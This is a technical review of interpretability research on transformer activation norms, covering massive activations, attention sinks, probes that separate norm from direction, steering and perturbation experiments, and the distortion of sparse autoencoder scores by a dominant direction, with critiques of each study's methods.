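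The residual stream carries the spikes forward almost unchanged, because later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the spike coordinates. A late layer then cancels the spikes by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 2 writes the spikes and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them. Between these layers, the token's direction barely changes, since adding a perpendicular vector of norm 5 to one of norm 1,500 turns it by only 0.2 degrees.

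### From a spike to an attention sink

Normalisation removes the overall scale of a spike token's vector, but the spikes still dominate its direction. In the LLaMA2-13B example, before its learned weights are applied, RMSNorm reduces −1,278 and −788 to about −61 and −38, and an entry of 0.4 to 0.02. Almost everything specific to the token disappears and the spikes keep fixed proportions, so every spike token gives the next attention block nearly the same input, whatever the text.

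The attention block multiplies this input by a matrix to get the token's key, so the key is nearly constant too. In many attention heads, the queries of other tokens match this constant key better than they match ordinary keys. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the scores for spike tokens were slightly positive on average, whereas many of the others were negative. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, give a lower bound for the weight on a token whose score exceeds that of each of the other T − 1 visible tokens by at least γ:

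weight ≥ 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−γ))

With 1,000 visible tokens, a lead of 5 guarantees a weight of 0.13, and a lead of 10 guarantees 0.96. A token that receives this much attention regardless of its meaning is called an *attention sink*.

Each token also supplies a *value vector*, and the head outputs the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. The sink's value vector is nearly constant, for the same reason as its key. Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and separated the sinks' contribution to the attention output from the rest. This contribution was almost identical at every position and very similar for other texts. They compare it to a *bias*, the constant b in a linear layer y = Wx + b.

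The sink also reduces the attention a head has left for other tokens. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink has only 0.1 left for the rest of the text. The share on the sink can vary with the query, so it may carry information about the input even if the spike that created the sink does not.

If massive activations exist to provide a bias, a model with a built-in bias should not develop them. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by training three versions of GPT-2. One had an extra learned key and value in each attention head, the same for every input. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. Another had a dedicated sink token at the start of every text and still developed them. The experiment used only a small GPT-2, but it supports the view that massive activations provide a bias for attention.

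Su and colleagues provide further support from hybrid models, in which some layers use full attention but most use linear attention, which needs less compute and keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. Massive activations peaked just before each full-attention layer. In small models trained with a single full-attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with that layer. In one model that they traced in detail, layer 11 wrote the large value, the token acted as a sink in the full attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value. With full attention in every third layer rather than every twelfth, the values persisted between the peaks, much as in an ordinary transformer.

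### Whether spikes and sinks need each other

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the sinks appear in the layers after the spike. But they concede that a sink is already visible in layer 7's attention, which runs before that layer's MLP writes the spike. They suggest that the first token's vector was already rigid by then. If so, the sink needed a stable direction but not an enormous value.

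Shangwen Sun and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that spikes and sinks occur together only because of common design choices. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table gives some of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads with a strong sink.

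| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

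The model whose largest activation was 92 had no massive activations by the 2024 criterion, but it had almost as many sinks as the baseline. DynamicTanh limits each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate cannot shrink the others, and the model that used it had the most sinks in the table. The model in the last row had spikes ten times larger than the baseline's but far fewer sinks. So spikes and sinks do not require each other. Shi and colleagues may still be right about Qwen3-4B, because a trained model can depend on one mechanism where another model would use a different one. Standard transformers seem to usually make a constant key with spikes, and models that cannot use spikes make it some other way.

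The papers also disagree about whether sinks are useful. Shangwen Sun and colleagues regard them as a workaround for a missing gate. A head with nothing relevant to attend to can put its attention on the sink, which is unnecessary if it has an explicit gate. They also think that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, because the sink ratio collapsed when training excluded short contexts. The gate result may help explain the small activations of Qwen3.5, whose full-attention layers have output gates, though this family differs from earlier ones in other ways. In the hybrid models of Su and colleagues, such gates made the spikes much smaller but didn't eliminate them.

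Shi and colleagues found that weakening a sink slightly improved a trained model's accuracy, but removing it did harm. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, from layer 7 onwards, they masked some coordinates of the first token's input to attention by setting them to zero, choosing those with the largest normalisation weights. Masking a tenth of the coordinates raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9 per cent. That fall is not a clean measure of the sink's value, because full masking deletes everything that attention could read from the first token. When they fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place, accuracy recovered to 62.2 per cent. Sinks are therefore useful to models that have learned to rely on them, but a model can learn to do without them with little loss of accuracy.

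### Replacing the value with zero and with its average

A value can be essential to a network's output even if it gives later layers no information about the input. Setting the value to zero tests whether the network depends on it. Replacing it with its average over many inputs removes its variation across inputs, which tests whether the network uses that variation.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran both tests on the layer where the massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual. They computed the averages from 100 text sequences. They then measured perplexity on WikiText and other text collections, and accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

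| Model and measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing as few as four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B reduced its accuracy across five benchmarks to 37 per cent. This is no better than guessing, since three of the benchmarks offer two options and the other two usually offer four. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no damage. Replacing the massive activations with their averages changed almost nothing, so their size affects the model's output but carries almost no information about the input.

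The natural variation was small. In LLaMA2-7B the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B it averaged −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. Once a spike dominates the vector, normalisation ensures that extra size makes little difference to what later sublayers receive. If both spikes in the LLaMA2-13B example doubled, the larger one would still be about 61 after RMSNorm. The training experiments of Shangwen Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell from 46 to 34 per cent.

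Zeroing the spikes might also break the model by changing the rest of the vector. Without the two spikes in the LLaMA2-13B example, RMSNorm would make every other entry about 21 times larger, which alone might be enough. Su and colleagues tested for such an effect in their hybrid models by deleting the largest coordinates while keeping RMSNorm's denominator at its original value. Accuracy still fell substantially, so losing the constant itself seems to cause much of the damage, at least in those models.

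The choice of average also matters. In six hybrid models, Su and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates before each full-attention layer, and mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Scores fell by 5 per cent of their original value on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and by 88 per cent on the hardest of three tests of retrieving a fact from a long text. In two of the models they also replaced the coordinates with an average, which did harm too. Mean retrieval accuracy in the larger model fell from 47.1 to 21.9 per cent, whereas zeroing four random coordinates had no effect on it. This need not contradict the LLaMA2 result, because Su and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a single prompt. If one token in a thousand has the value 2,000 and the others are near zero, the average is about 2, so the replacement nearly deletes the spike. A test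 of whether the spike carries information needs the average at the same position and coordinate over different inputs.

Replacing each spike with the correct average still keeps it at its original position, and that position carries some information. In LLaMA2-7B, a spike appears at either the first token or the first full stop or newline, so later layers could use it to recognise those places. An investigator could test this by adding the average spike to a different token, or by removing the spike from the full stop and leaving the first token alone. A positive result would show that the presence of a spike matters, which even a strict direction-only account allows.

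### Register tokens and frequent words

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported that some of these models produce patch tokens with unusually high norms, often in uninformative parts of the background, and proposed that the models reuse these tokens for internal computation. They added *register tokens*, extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image, for the models to use instead. Attention maps became smoother and performance improved. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the registers collect global information about the image. If so, their contents should differ between images.

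Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this on a version of the image model DINOv2 that has four registers. They replaced each register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. Accuracy on ImageNet classification changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the four model sizes (81.9 to 81.7 per cent, 84.8 to 85.0, 86.3 to 86.2, and 87.0 both times for the largest). For this task, then, the registers work as constants. They might still hold information about the image that other tasks need, such as describing a scene, and testing that would require repeating the replacement on those tasks.

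The evidence about high-norm patches in models without registers is weaker. In a version of the image model CLIP, zeroing the two largest activations caused a significant drop in accuracy, while setting them to their averages caused a negligible one. But this changed only two coordinates of the patch's vector, so the large coordinates could be constant while the others hold global information about the image. Both interpretations could then be correct for the same patch. Replacing all the other coordinates with their averages while keeping the two large ones would test for that information.

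Massive activations affect a few tokens in the middle layers, but language models also have outlier dimensions in the last layer, which take extreme values for most inputs. In 2025, Macocco and colleagues argued that these dimensions favour frequent tokens, and that this is a useful heuristic. Suppose such a dimension has the value 10 after the final normalisation, and the unembedding matrix gives it a weight of 0.3 for "the" and −0.1 for a rare word. It then adds 3 to the logit for "the" and subtracts 1 from the logit for the rare word, which multiplies the odds in favour of "the" by e⁴, or about 55. A constant value of 10 would give a fixed preference for common words, but if the value falls to 5 when the context calls for a rare word, the factor is only about 7, and the size of the value carries information about the context.

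Replacing the value with its average over inputs can distinguish the two cases if the investigator takes two precautions. First, they should repeat the test with the denominator of the final normalisation held fixed, because a large value in the last layer also raises the norm and so lowers the model's confidence, as entropy neurons do. Second, they should measure the loss separately for frequent and rare target words. Most words in a text are common, so a fixed preference for them could make rare words much harder to predict while barely changing the average loss.

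## Separating norm from direction with probes and matched perturbations

Once investigators know where the norm can have an effect and have set aside the tokens with massive activations, they can compare norm and direction using probes and perturbations. Probes test which of the two contains information about the input, while perturbations test which one the output depends on. The two methods can give different answers, as they did for massive activations.

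### Probing the vector, its direction and its norm

The first procedure is to train the same kind of probe separately on the raw activation vector, the normalised vector and the norm alone. If probes do as well on normalised vectors as on raw ones, and no better than guessing on the norms, the norm probably does not encode the feature.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) ran this test on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven models.

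| Dataset | Raw vector | Normalised vector | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.6–86.0% | 58.4–85.5% | 50.5–57.9% |
| SST-2 | 71.6–92.8% | 71.0–93.0% | 45.2–53.4% |
| CivilComments | 65.9–84.0% | 65.0–84.5% | 46.6–56.8% |
| IMDB | 75.4–91.2% | 74.5–91.0% | 47.9–55.1% |

Normalising changed the accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes averaged 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common classes. On TruthfulQA they scored above 50 per cent for all seven models, so the norm may carry a weak signal there, but the accuracies have no reported margins of error.

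A norm that hardly varies can't encode much, so Aparin and Gaintseva also measured its spread. Three-quarters of the way through the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was 6 to 9 per cent of its mean. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53 per cent, and the norm-only probes failed there too, so a lack of variation does not explain the null result. Gemma is a less informative case, however, because the raw probes were also weaker on it. When they pooled all the prompt tokens, this ratio rose to between 100 and 479 per cent, largely because the first token acts as an attention sink. A norm-only probe trained on pooled tokens may therefore mostly detect the first token.

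The three probes can still miss information in the norm. A linear probe cannot compute the norm from the raw vector, as the example of (5, 0) and (−5, 0) showed, so it may do no better on the raw vector than on the normalised one even when the norm is informative. If the vector contains a component of constant length, the norm may also be recoverable after normalising. A linear probe on the norm can only apply a threshold. If true statements had norms near 20, and false ones had norms near 15 or 25 in equal numbers, the norm would separate them perfectly, but no threshold could classify more than 75 per cent correctly. A small non-linear probe on the norm avoids this problem.

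An earlier experiment used such a probe and had better controls. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) worked with sentence vectors from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and from BERT, an early transformer. They randomised the direction, the norm, or both, leaving the other property unchanged when they randomised only one. They trained every probe 50 times and compared 99 per cent confidence intervals. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

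With the direction of BERT's vectors randomised, a probe could still use the norm to detect that two neighbouring words had swapped places, scoring 0.556, and that a noun or verb had been replaced, scoring 0.527. Both scores fell to chance when the norm was randomised too. The intact vectors scored 0.938 and 0.640, so the norm carried only a little of the information. Randomising the norm alone left the score for swapped words at 0.937, so the norm added nothing to the direction on that task. Comparing raw and normalised vectors would not have revealed the information in the norm, so the norm needs its own probe.

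GloVe's norm instead carried information about sentence length (0.548) and the depth of the sentence's syntactic tree (0.514). Klubička and Kelleher list neither among the properties in BERT's norm. The sentence-length result may be a by-product of their method, because they averaged word vectors to make each sentence vector. The average of four perpendicular vectors of length one has norm 0.5, and the average of sixteen has norm 0.25. Longer sentences would therefore tend to have shorter vectors even if no word's norm encoded anything.

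### Scaling the norm at a fixed angle

Probes cannot show whether the network uses the norm, so Aparin and Gaintseva also intervened on it. For each concept they computed a unit vector s from the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples. They then replaced the activation vector h at every token position with

y = β‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where v is the unit vector perpendicular to s in the plane that contains h and s. The number γ sets the cosine between the new vector and the concept direction, and β multiplies the norm. Suppose h has norm 20 and γ is 0.7. With β = 1, the new vector has 14 units along s and about 14.3 along v. With β = 1.2, it has the same direction and a norm of 24.

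They steered at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, and measured the change in a task score, such as the share of generated texts with positive sentiment. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, divided by the unsteered model's perplexity. The table gives averages over models and datasets.

| γ | Perplexity ratio, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change (points), β = 0.9 | β = 1.2 |
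|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.5 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +2.3 | +4.8 |

The norm hardly mattered under weak steering, but at γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the perplexity ratio by a factor of 1.8, and β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability. But a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is still badly broken, and measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the larger norm removed only about an eighth of the damage. The best β at high γ was the largest one they tried, so the optimum may be higher.

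They suggest that the norm provides "representational capacity", so forcing a strong concept into a vector of fixed length leaves less room for everything else. However, normalisation removes β before the next sublayer, so the norm can matter only by changing how far later additions turn the vector. Steering gives the later layers unusual inputs, and a larger norm reduces the effect of whatever they add in response. This explanation doesn't rely on capacity, and it also predicts that β should matter most when steering is strong.

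A comparison with additive steering fits this explanation. In one variant, Aparin and Gaintseva added just enough of s to each token's vector to reach the same γ, without restoring the norm. For a vector of norm 20 that starts perpendicular to s, reaching γ = 0.7 requires adding about 19.6 units, which raises the norm to 28, as if β were 1.4. At high γ, this variant usually had much lower perplexity than steering with β = 1, and it preserved more accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

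However, when they added the same multiple of s to every token's vector, restoring the original norm made little difference to perplexity. The norm's effect therefore seems to depend on how steering distributes the change in angle across tokens, which neither explanation accounts for yet.

The β test cannot show that the norm carries information about the input, because it multiplies every token's norm by the same factor and so leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Detecting such information requires changing the norms relative to one another, for example by swapping them between tokens.

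### Moving the norm and the angle by equal distances

A second procedure compares the effects of changing the norm and changing the direction. The comparison is fair only if both changes are the same size, so in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) move each activation vector by the same Euclidean distance δ in both cases.

Multiplying h by α moves it by |α − 1| · ‖h‖. Setting this equal to δ gives

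α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

A rotation by an angle θ keeps the norm, and the old and new vectors form two equal sides of a triangle. By the law of cosines, the square of the third side is 2‖h‖²(1 − cos θ). Setting this equal to δ² gives

cos θ = 1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)

A vector of norm 20 moves a distance of 5 if it is scaled by 0.75 or 1.25, or if it is rotated by about 14.4 degrees (cos θ = 1 − 25/800 ≈ 0.969).

Vardhan and Teja applied these changes to Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates. They perturbed every token position at each of layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically 15 to 25. They scaled activations up or down at random and rotated them towards random directions. They then measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia articles and the accuracy on subject-verb agreement. The agreement test has 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the model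 is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Distance δ | Added loss, scaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio | Agreement accuracy, scaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | – | – |
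| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | – | – |

Rotation increased the loss far more than scaling did, but scaling reduced agreement accuracy more. At a distance of 5, scaling lowered it by 20.4 points and rotation by 1.6. Vardhan and Teja call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for two kinds of damage that each impair a different ability. They conclude that direction and norm have partly separate roles.

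To trace the damage, they saved the outputs of the attention blocks from an unperturbed run and inserted them into a perturbed one. This removed 28.4 per cent of the loss added by rotation and 15.2 per cent of the loss added by scaling. Inserting saved LayerNorm outputs for layers 8 to 15 removed 13.7 per cent for rotation and 29.9 per cent for scaling. They infer that direction acts largely through attention and the norm partly through LayerNorm, though about 70 per cent of the added loss in each case remains unexplained.

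They also looked for syntactic information in the norm. The norm correlated weakly (r = 0.142) with parse depth, the number of steps between a word and the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Scaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, and rotation reduced it to 0.126. Probes for part of speech reached 82.3 per cent accuracy on full vectors, 81.6 on directions alone and 29.7 on norms alone, against a chance level they put at 16.7. They interpret these results to mean that direction encodes a word's category, while the norm encodes its place in the tree and affects how the model uses the category.

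The loss result is expected, because normalisation removes the effect of scaling on the next sublayer's input but not the effect of rotation. The agreement result is more surprising and would be stronger evidence that the norm encodes something, but it depends on several questionable steps.

### Problems with the match

The two perturbations are the same size only at the first perturbed layer. By layer 15 the rotated vectors were 35.9 units from their original positions and the scaled ones 12.7, and by the last layer the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge this and regard the difference as partly a finding about how the network responds to errors in direction. But part of it may come from perturbing eight layers in a row. If each layer's scaling is up or down at random, an increase of 5 in the norm at one layer can be cancelled by a decrease of 5 at the next. Rotations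 towards random directions in 1,024 dimensions almost never cancel, so two that each move the vector by 5 together move it by about 7. A cleaner test would perturb one layer at a time.

Repeated scaling can also change a vector's direction. Scaling down subtracts δ from the norm, so if δ exceeds the norm, α is negative and the vector reverses. For example, a distance of 20 multiplies a vector of norm 15 by −0.33. A distance of 10 could also reverse a vector over several layers. One downward step reduces a norm of 18 to 8, and a second would reverse the vector unless the layer in between had raised the norm to at least 10. Reversed directions may therefore account for some of the drop in agreement at the larger distances.

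A rotation with δ = 5 raised perplexity from about 61 to about 2,600, yet in the agreement test the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 88 per cent of the time. This could happen if the rotation lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair by similar amounts. Scaling up and scaling down probably affect those probabilities differently, so if one sentence was scaled up and the other down, the comparison would contain noise unrelated to grammar. Applying the same scaling factors to both sentences, and reporting the results for each sign separately, would remove this problem.

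Random rotations may also be too weak a test of whether direction matters for agreement. In 1,024 dimensions, a random displacement of length 5 typically moves a vector only 5/√1,024, or about 0.16 units, along any particular direction. If a direction represents whether a noun is plural, a random rotation therefore hardly changes that feature. Rotating the vector the same distance towards that direction could do much more harm. Aparin and Gaintseva found such a difference when they turned vectors by 0.2 radians while keeping norms and concept scores fixed. Random turns raised perplexity by 15 to 21 per cent, while turns towards the directions in which activations vary most raised it by 32 to 43 per cent, although each range comes from only two settings.

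Daniel (2024) found another problem with the baseline directions in earlier perturbation experiments. Experimenters had constructed them by subtracting the original activation vector, so moving in such a direction partly removes that vector and isn't a neutral comparison. Daniel proposes random directions based on the covariance of real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

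Euclidean distance is an imperfect measure of how large a change is for the network. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) compared paraphrases of a sentence with sentences of different meaning, matching pairs whose activations had moved by nearly the same distance (within 10 per cent). In 5.8 to 24.1 per cent of the matched pairs in four language models, the change of meaning altered the predicted probabilities at least twice as much as the paraphrase did. A ratio of 1.4 or 2.2 between two kinds of perturbation is therefore hard to interpret, though a ratio of 42.9 is much less likely to come from imperfect matching alone.

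### The repairs, the parse-depth correlation and other models

The attention and LayerNorm repairs do not isolate separate routes for the damage. Inserting clean LayerNorm outputs gives every attention block and MLP in those layers a clean input, and therefore a clean output. If both repairs covered layers 8 to 15, the LayerNorm repair includes the attention repair. Yet it removed less of the damage from rotation (13.7 per cent against 28.4), perhaps because clean outputs fit badly with a stream that is still perturbed. The percentages therefore do not measure how much damage flows through each component. LayerNorm also cancels a change of scale, so after scaling, the LayerNorm repair corrects the later change in direction.

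A correlation of 0.142 means that parse depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the norm (0.142² ≈ 0.02). Part of this could come from a word's frequency or its position in the sentence, which may both be related to depth and the norm. Adding 5 to some norms and subtracting 5 from others weakens any correlation with the norm, while rotation by definition leaves the norm unchanged at the layer where it acts. The fall in the correlation after scaling therefore does not show that the model uses the norm.

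The part-of-speech results are also inconsistent. Probes on full vectors have an accuracy of 82.3 per cent in the headline result, but in a breakdown by layer they average 91.6 per cent and never fall below 87.3. Normalising the vectors lowers accuracy by less than one point in the headline result but by about twelve points on average in the breakdown, so it is unclear whether removing the norm matters. The norm-only probes reached 33 to 40 per cent in layers 0 and 4, but only about 19 per cent in layers 8, 12 and 16. The perturbations acted on layers 8 to 15, where the norm seems to contain almost no information about parts of speech, though it could still contain information about parse depth.

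Some of the pattern held in other models. In Pythia-1.4B, rotation added 56.8 times as much loss as scaling at a distance of 2. Vardhan and Teja suggest, cautiously, that larger models depend more on direction. However, the ratio is highest for small displacements, so if the larger model has larger norms, the same distance would be a smaller relative change, and that alone would raise the ratio. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, the ratio was 32.7. There, attention repair removed more of the damage from scaling (34.4 per cent) than from rotation (27.0 per cent), the reverse of the Pythia result.

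In TinyLlama-1.1B the loss result reversed, and scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses instead of LayerNorm. But both kinds of normalisation cancel a uniform change of scale, so the choice between them cannot explain the reversal by itself. Another possible explanation is that TinyLlama's activation vectors are shorter. Scaling down by a distance of 2 halves a vector of norm 4 but reverses the direction of a vector of norm 1. Choosing δ as a fixed fraction of each vector's norm, such as 10 per cent, would test this.

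The perturbation experiments therefore provide good evidence that small random rotations increase the loss of Pythia and OPT much more than small changes in norm do, but much weaker evidence that the norm encodes syntactic structure.

### Extreme values without their coordinates

An informal analysis of six small models (three Pythia and three GPT-2) suggests another way that magnitude might carry information. The analyst used sentences on ten subjects, written in twelve styles or languages. For each layer and each combination of subject and style or language, the analyst estimated the distribution of activation values, ignoring which coordinate each value came from. The analyst then assigned each new sentence to the combination whose distribution made its values most likely.

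The method recognised Japanese very well, and Spanish and all-capitals text moderately well. For many subjects the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.2 and 0.35. Using only values in the tails of the distribution improved the average score by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles in four of the models, but failed almost completely in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The analyst suggests that extreme values may carry meaning wherever they occur in the vector.

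The result shows that a classifier can do without the coordinates. It does not show that the network ignores them. If extreme values nearly always fall on the same few coordinates, as massive activations and outlier features do, then discarding the coordinate labels loses little, and the values may be ordinary strengths along a few fixed directions. Several controls could separate these possibilities:

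- **Remove the first token and known massive activations, and match the number of tokens.** These models split Japanese and capitalised English into more tokens than ordinary English. A longer sentence dilutes the first token's extreme values, which could reveal the language without any code in the magnitudes.
- **Normalise every vector.** A difference in norms alone would change the distribution of values.
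- **Apply one random rotation to all the vectors.** This preserves every norm and angle but spreads an extreme coordinate over many others. If the classifier still works, it probably relies on norms. If it fails, it relied on strengths along particular axes.
- **Exchange extreme values between sentences.** If swapping the values of a Japanese and an English sentence at the same coordinates does not affect the model's predictions, the model probably doesn't use the information.

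### Why sentiment and syntax can give different answers

The null result for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment is compatible with a positive result for syntax. These are properties of a whole text, whereas parse depth differs from word to word. A norm could vary with a word's role in a sentence and still be the same, on average, for positive and negative reviews. The models and layers also differ. Aparin and Gaintseva tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, while Vardhan and Teja obtained the agreement result in the middle layers of Pythia.

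The two results also come from different kinds of test. A norm-only probe tests what information the norm carries, while scaling tests whether the model's output depends on the norm. Subject-verb agreement could depend on the norm even if the norm encodes no syntax. The choice between "run" and "runs" may depend on a small difference in logits, and changing how far later layers turn the vector could easily change that choice. In that case, the norm sets the balance between what the stream already contains and what later layers add. Alternatively, later layers may use the norm as information about a word's position in the grammatical tree.

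An experiment that exchanges norms between tokens could decide between them. It would act on one layer, keep every direction fixed, leave the first token alone and compare three changes:

1. Exchange the norms of two words at different parse depths.
2. Exchange the norms of two words at the same depth, choosing pairs whose norms differ by as much as in the first change.
3. Multiply every norm in the sentence by one factor.

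If the network reads parse depth from the norm, the first change should damage agreement more than the second, after controlling for word frequency and position. Exchanging the norms of "key" and "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets" should also make the model more likely to continue with "are". If the norm only determines how large a word's vector is relative to later additions, the first two changes should do similar damage, and the third should also cause errors even though it preserves the ratios between the words' norms.

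## Correcting dictionary scores for a dominant direction

Massive activations also dominate cosines, so they can mislead an investigator who never measures a norm. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine of two vectors u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, an early transformer whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates, the average cosine was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent of it. When they dropped one coordinate from the last layer, the new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the old ones, so mostly different pairs now looked similar.

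Although these coordinates strongly affected the cosines, setting them to zero in the last layer barely changed the predictions of XLNet and GPT-2. Zeroing massive activations where they first appear does far more harm, as the LLaMA2 experiments showed. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Newer models have the same problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.85 in the middle layers of models from five families, and at least 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3.

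Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar distortion in the scores of SAEs. The dominant direction is the *first principal component*, or PC1, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most once their mean has been subtracted. A few very long vectors can determine it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a version of this for vectors without the mean subtracted. They show that the best single direction captures at least the squared length of the longest vector plus the squared lengths of the other vectors' components along it. If one token has norm 1,500 and 99 others have norm 72, roughly as in LLaMA2-13B, the squared length is 2,250,000 for the first token and about 513,000 for the others combined. One direction then accounts for at least 81 per cent of the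 total squared length.

### Splitting the unexplained variance

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. Most were *TopK* SAEs, which keep the 64 largest strengths for each token, set the others to zero and don't penalize the strengths' size. The usual score for such a dictionary is the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained, which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean.

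The error vector for each token has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the error. The same holds for the variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, and U stands for the unexplained fraction, then

U_total = w · U_PC1 + (1 − w) · U_rest

An SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, because errors there are so costly, so U_PC1 is close to zero. This leaves

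U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888 per cent, so of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along PC1 and 112 lie elsewhere. The SAE fails to explain 37 units, nearly all of them among the 112. It therefore explains 99.96 per cent of the total variance but leaves 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, which is about 890 times the reported error of 0.037 per cent. A method that recorded only each token's position along PC1 would explain 99.89 per cent of the total variance.

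| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The correction can reverse a comparison between dictionaries. The Qwen dictionary's total error is 180 times smaller than the Gemma-2-9B dictionary's, but its error outside PC1 is larger.

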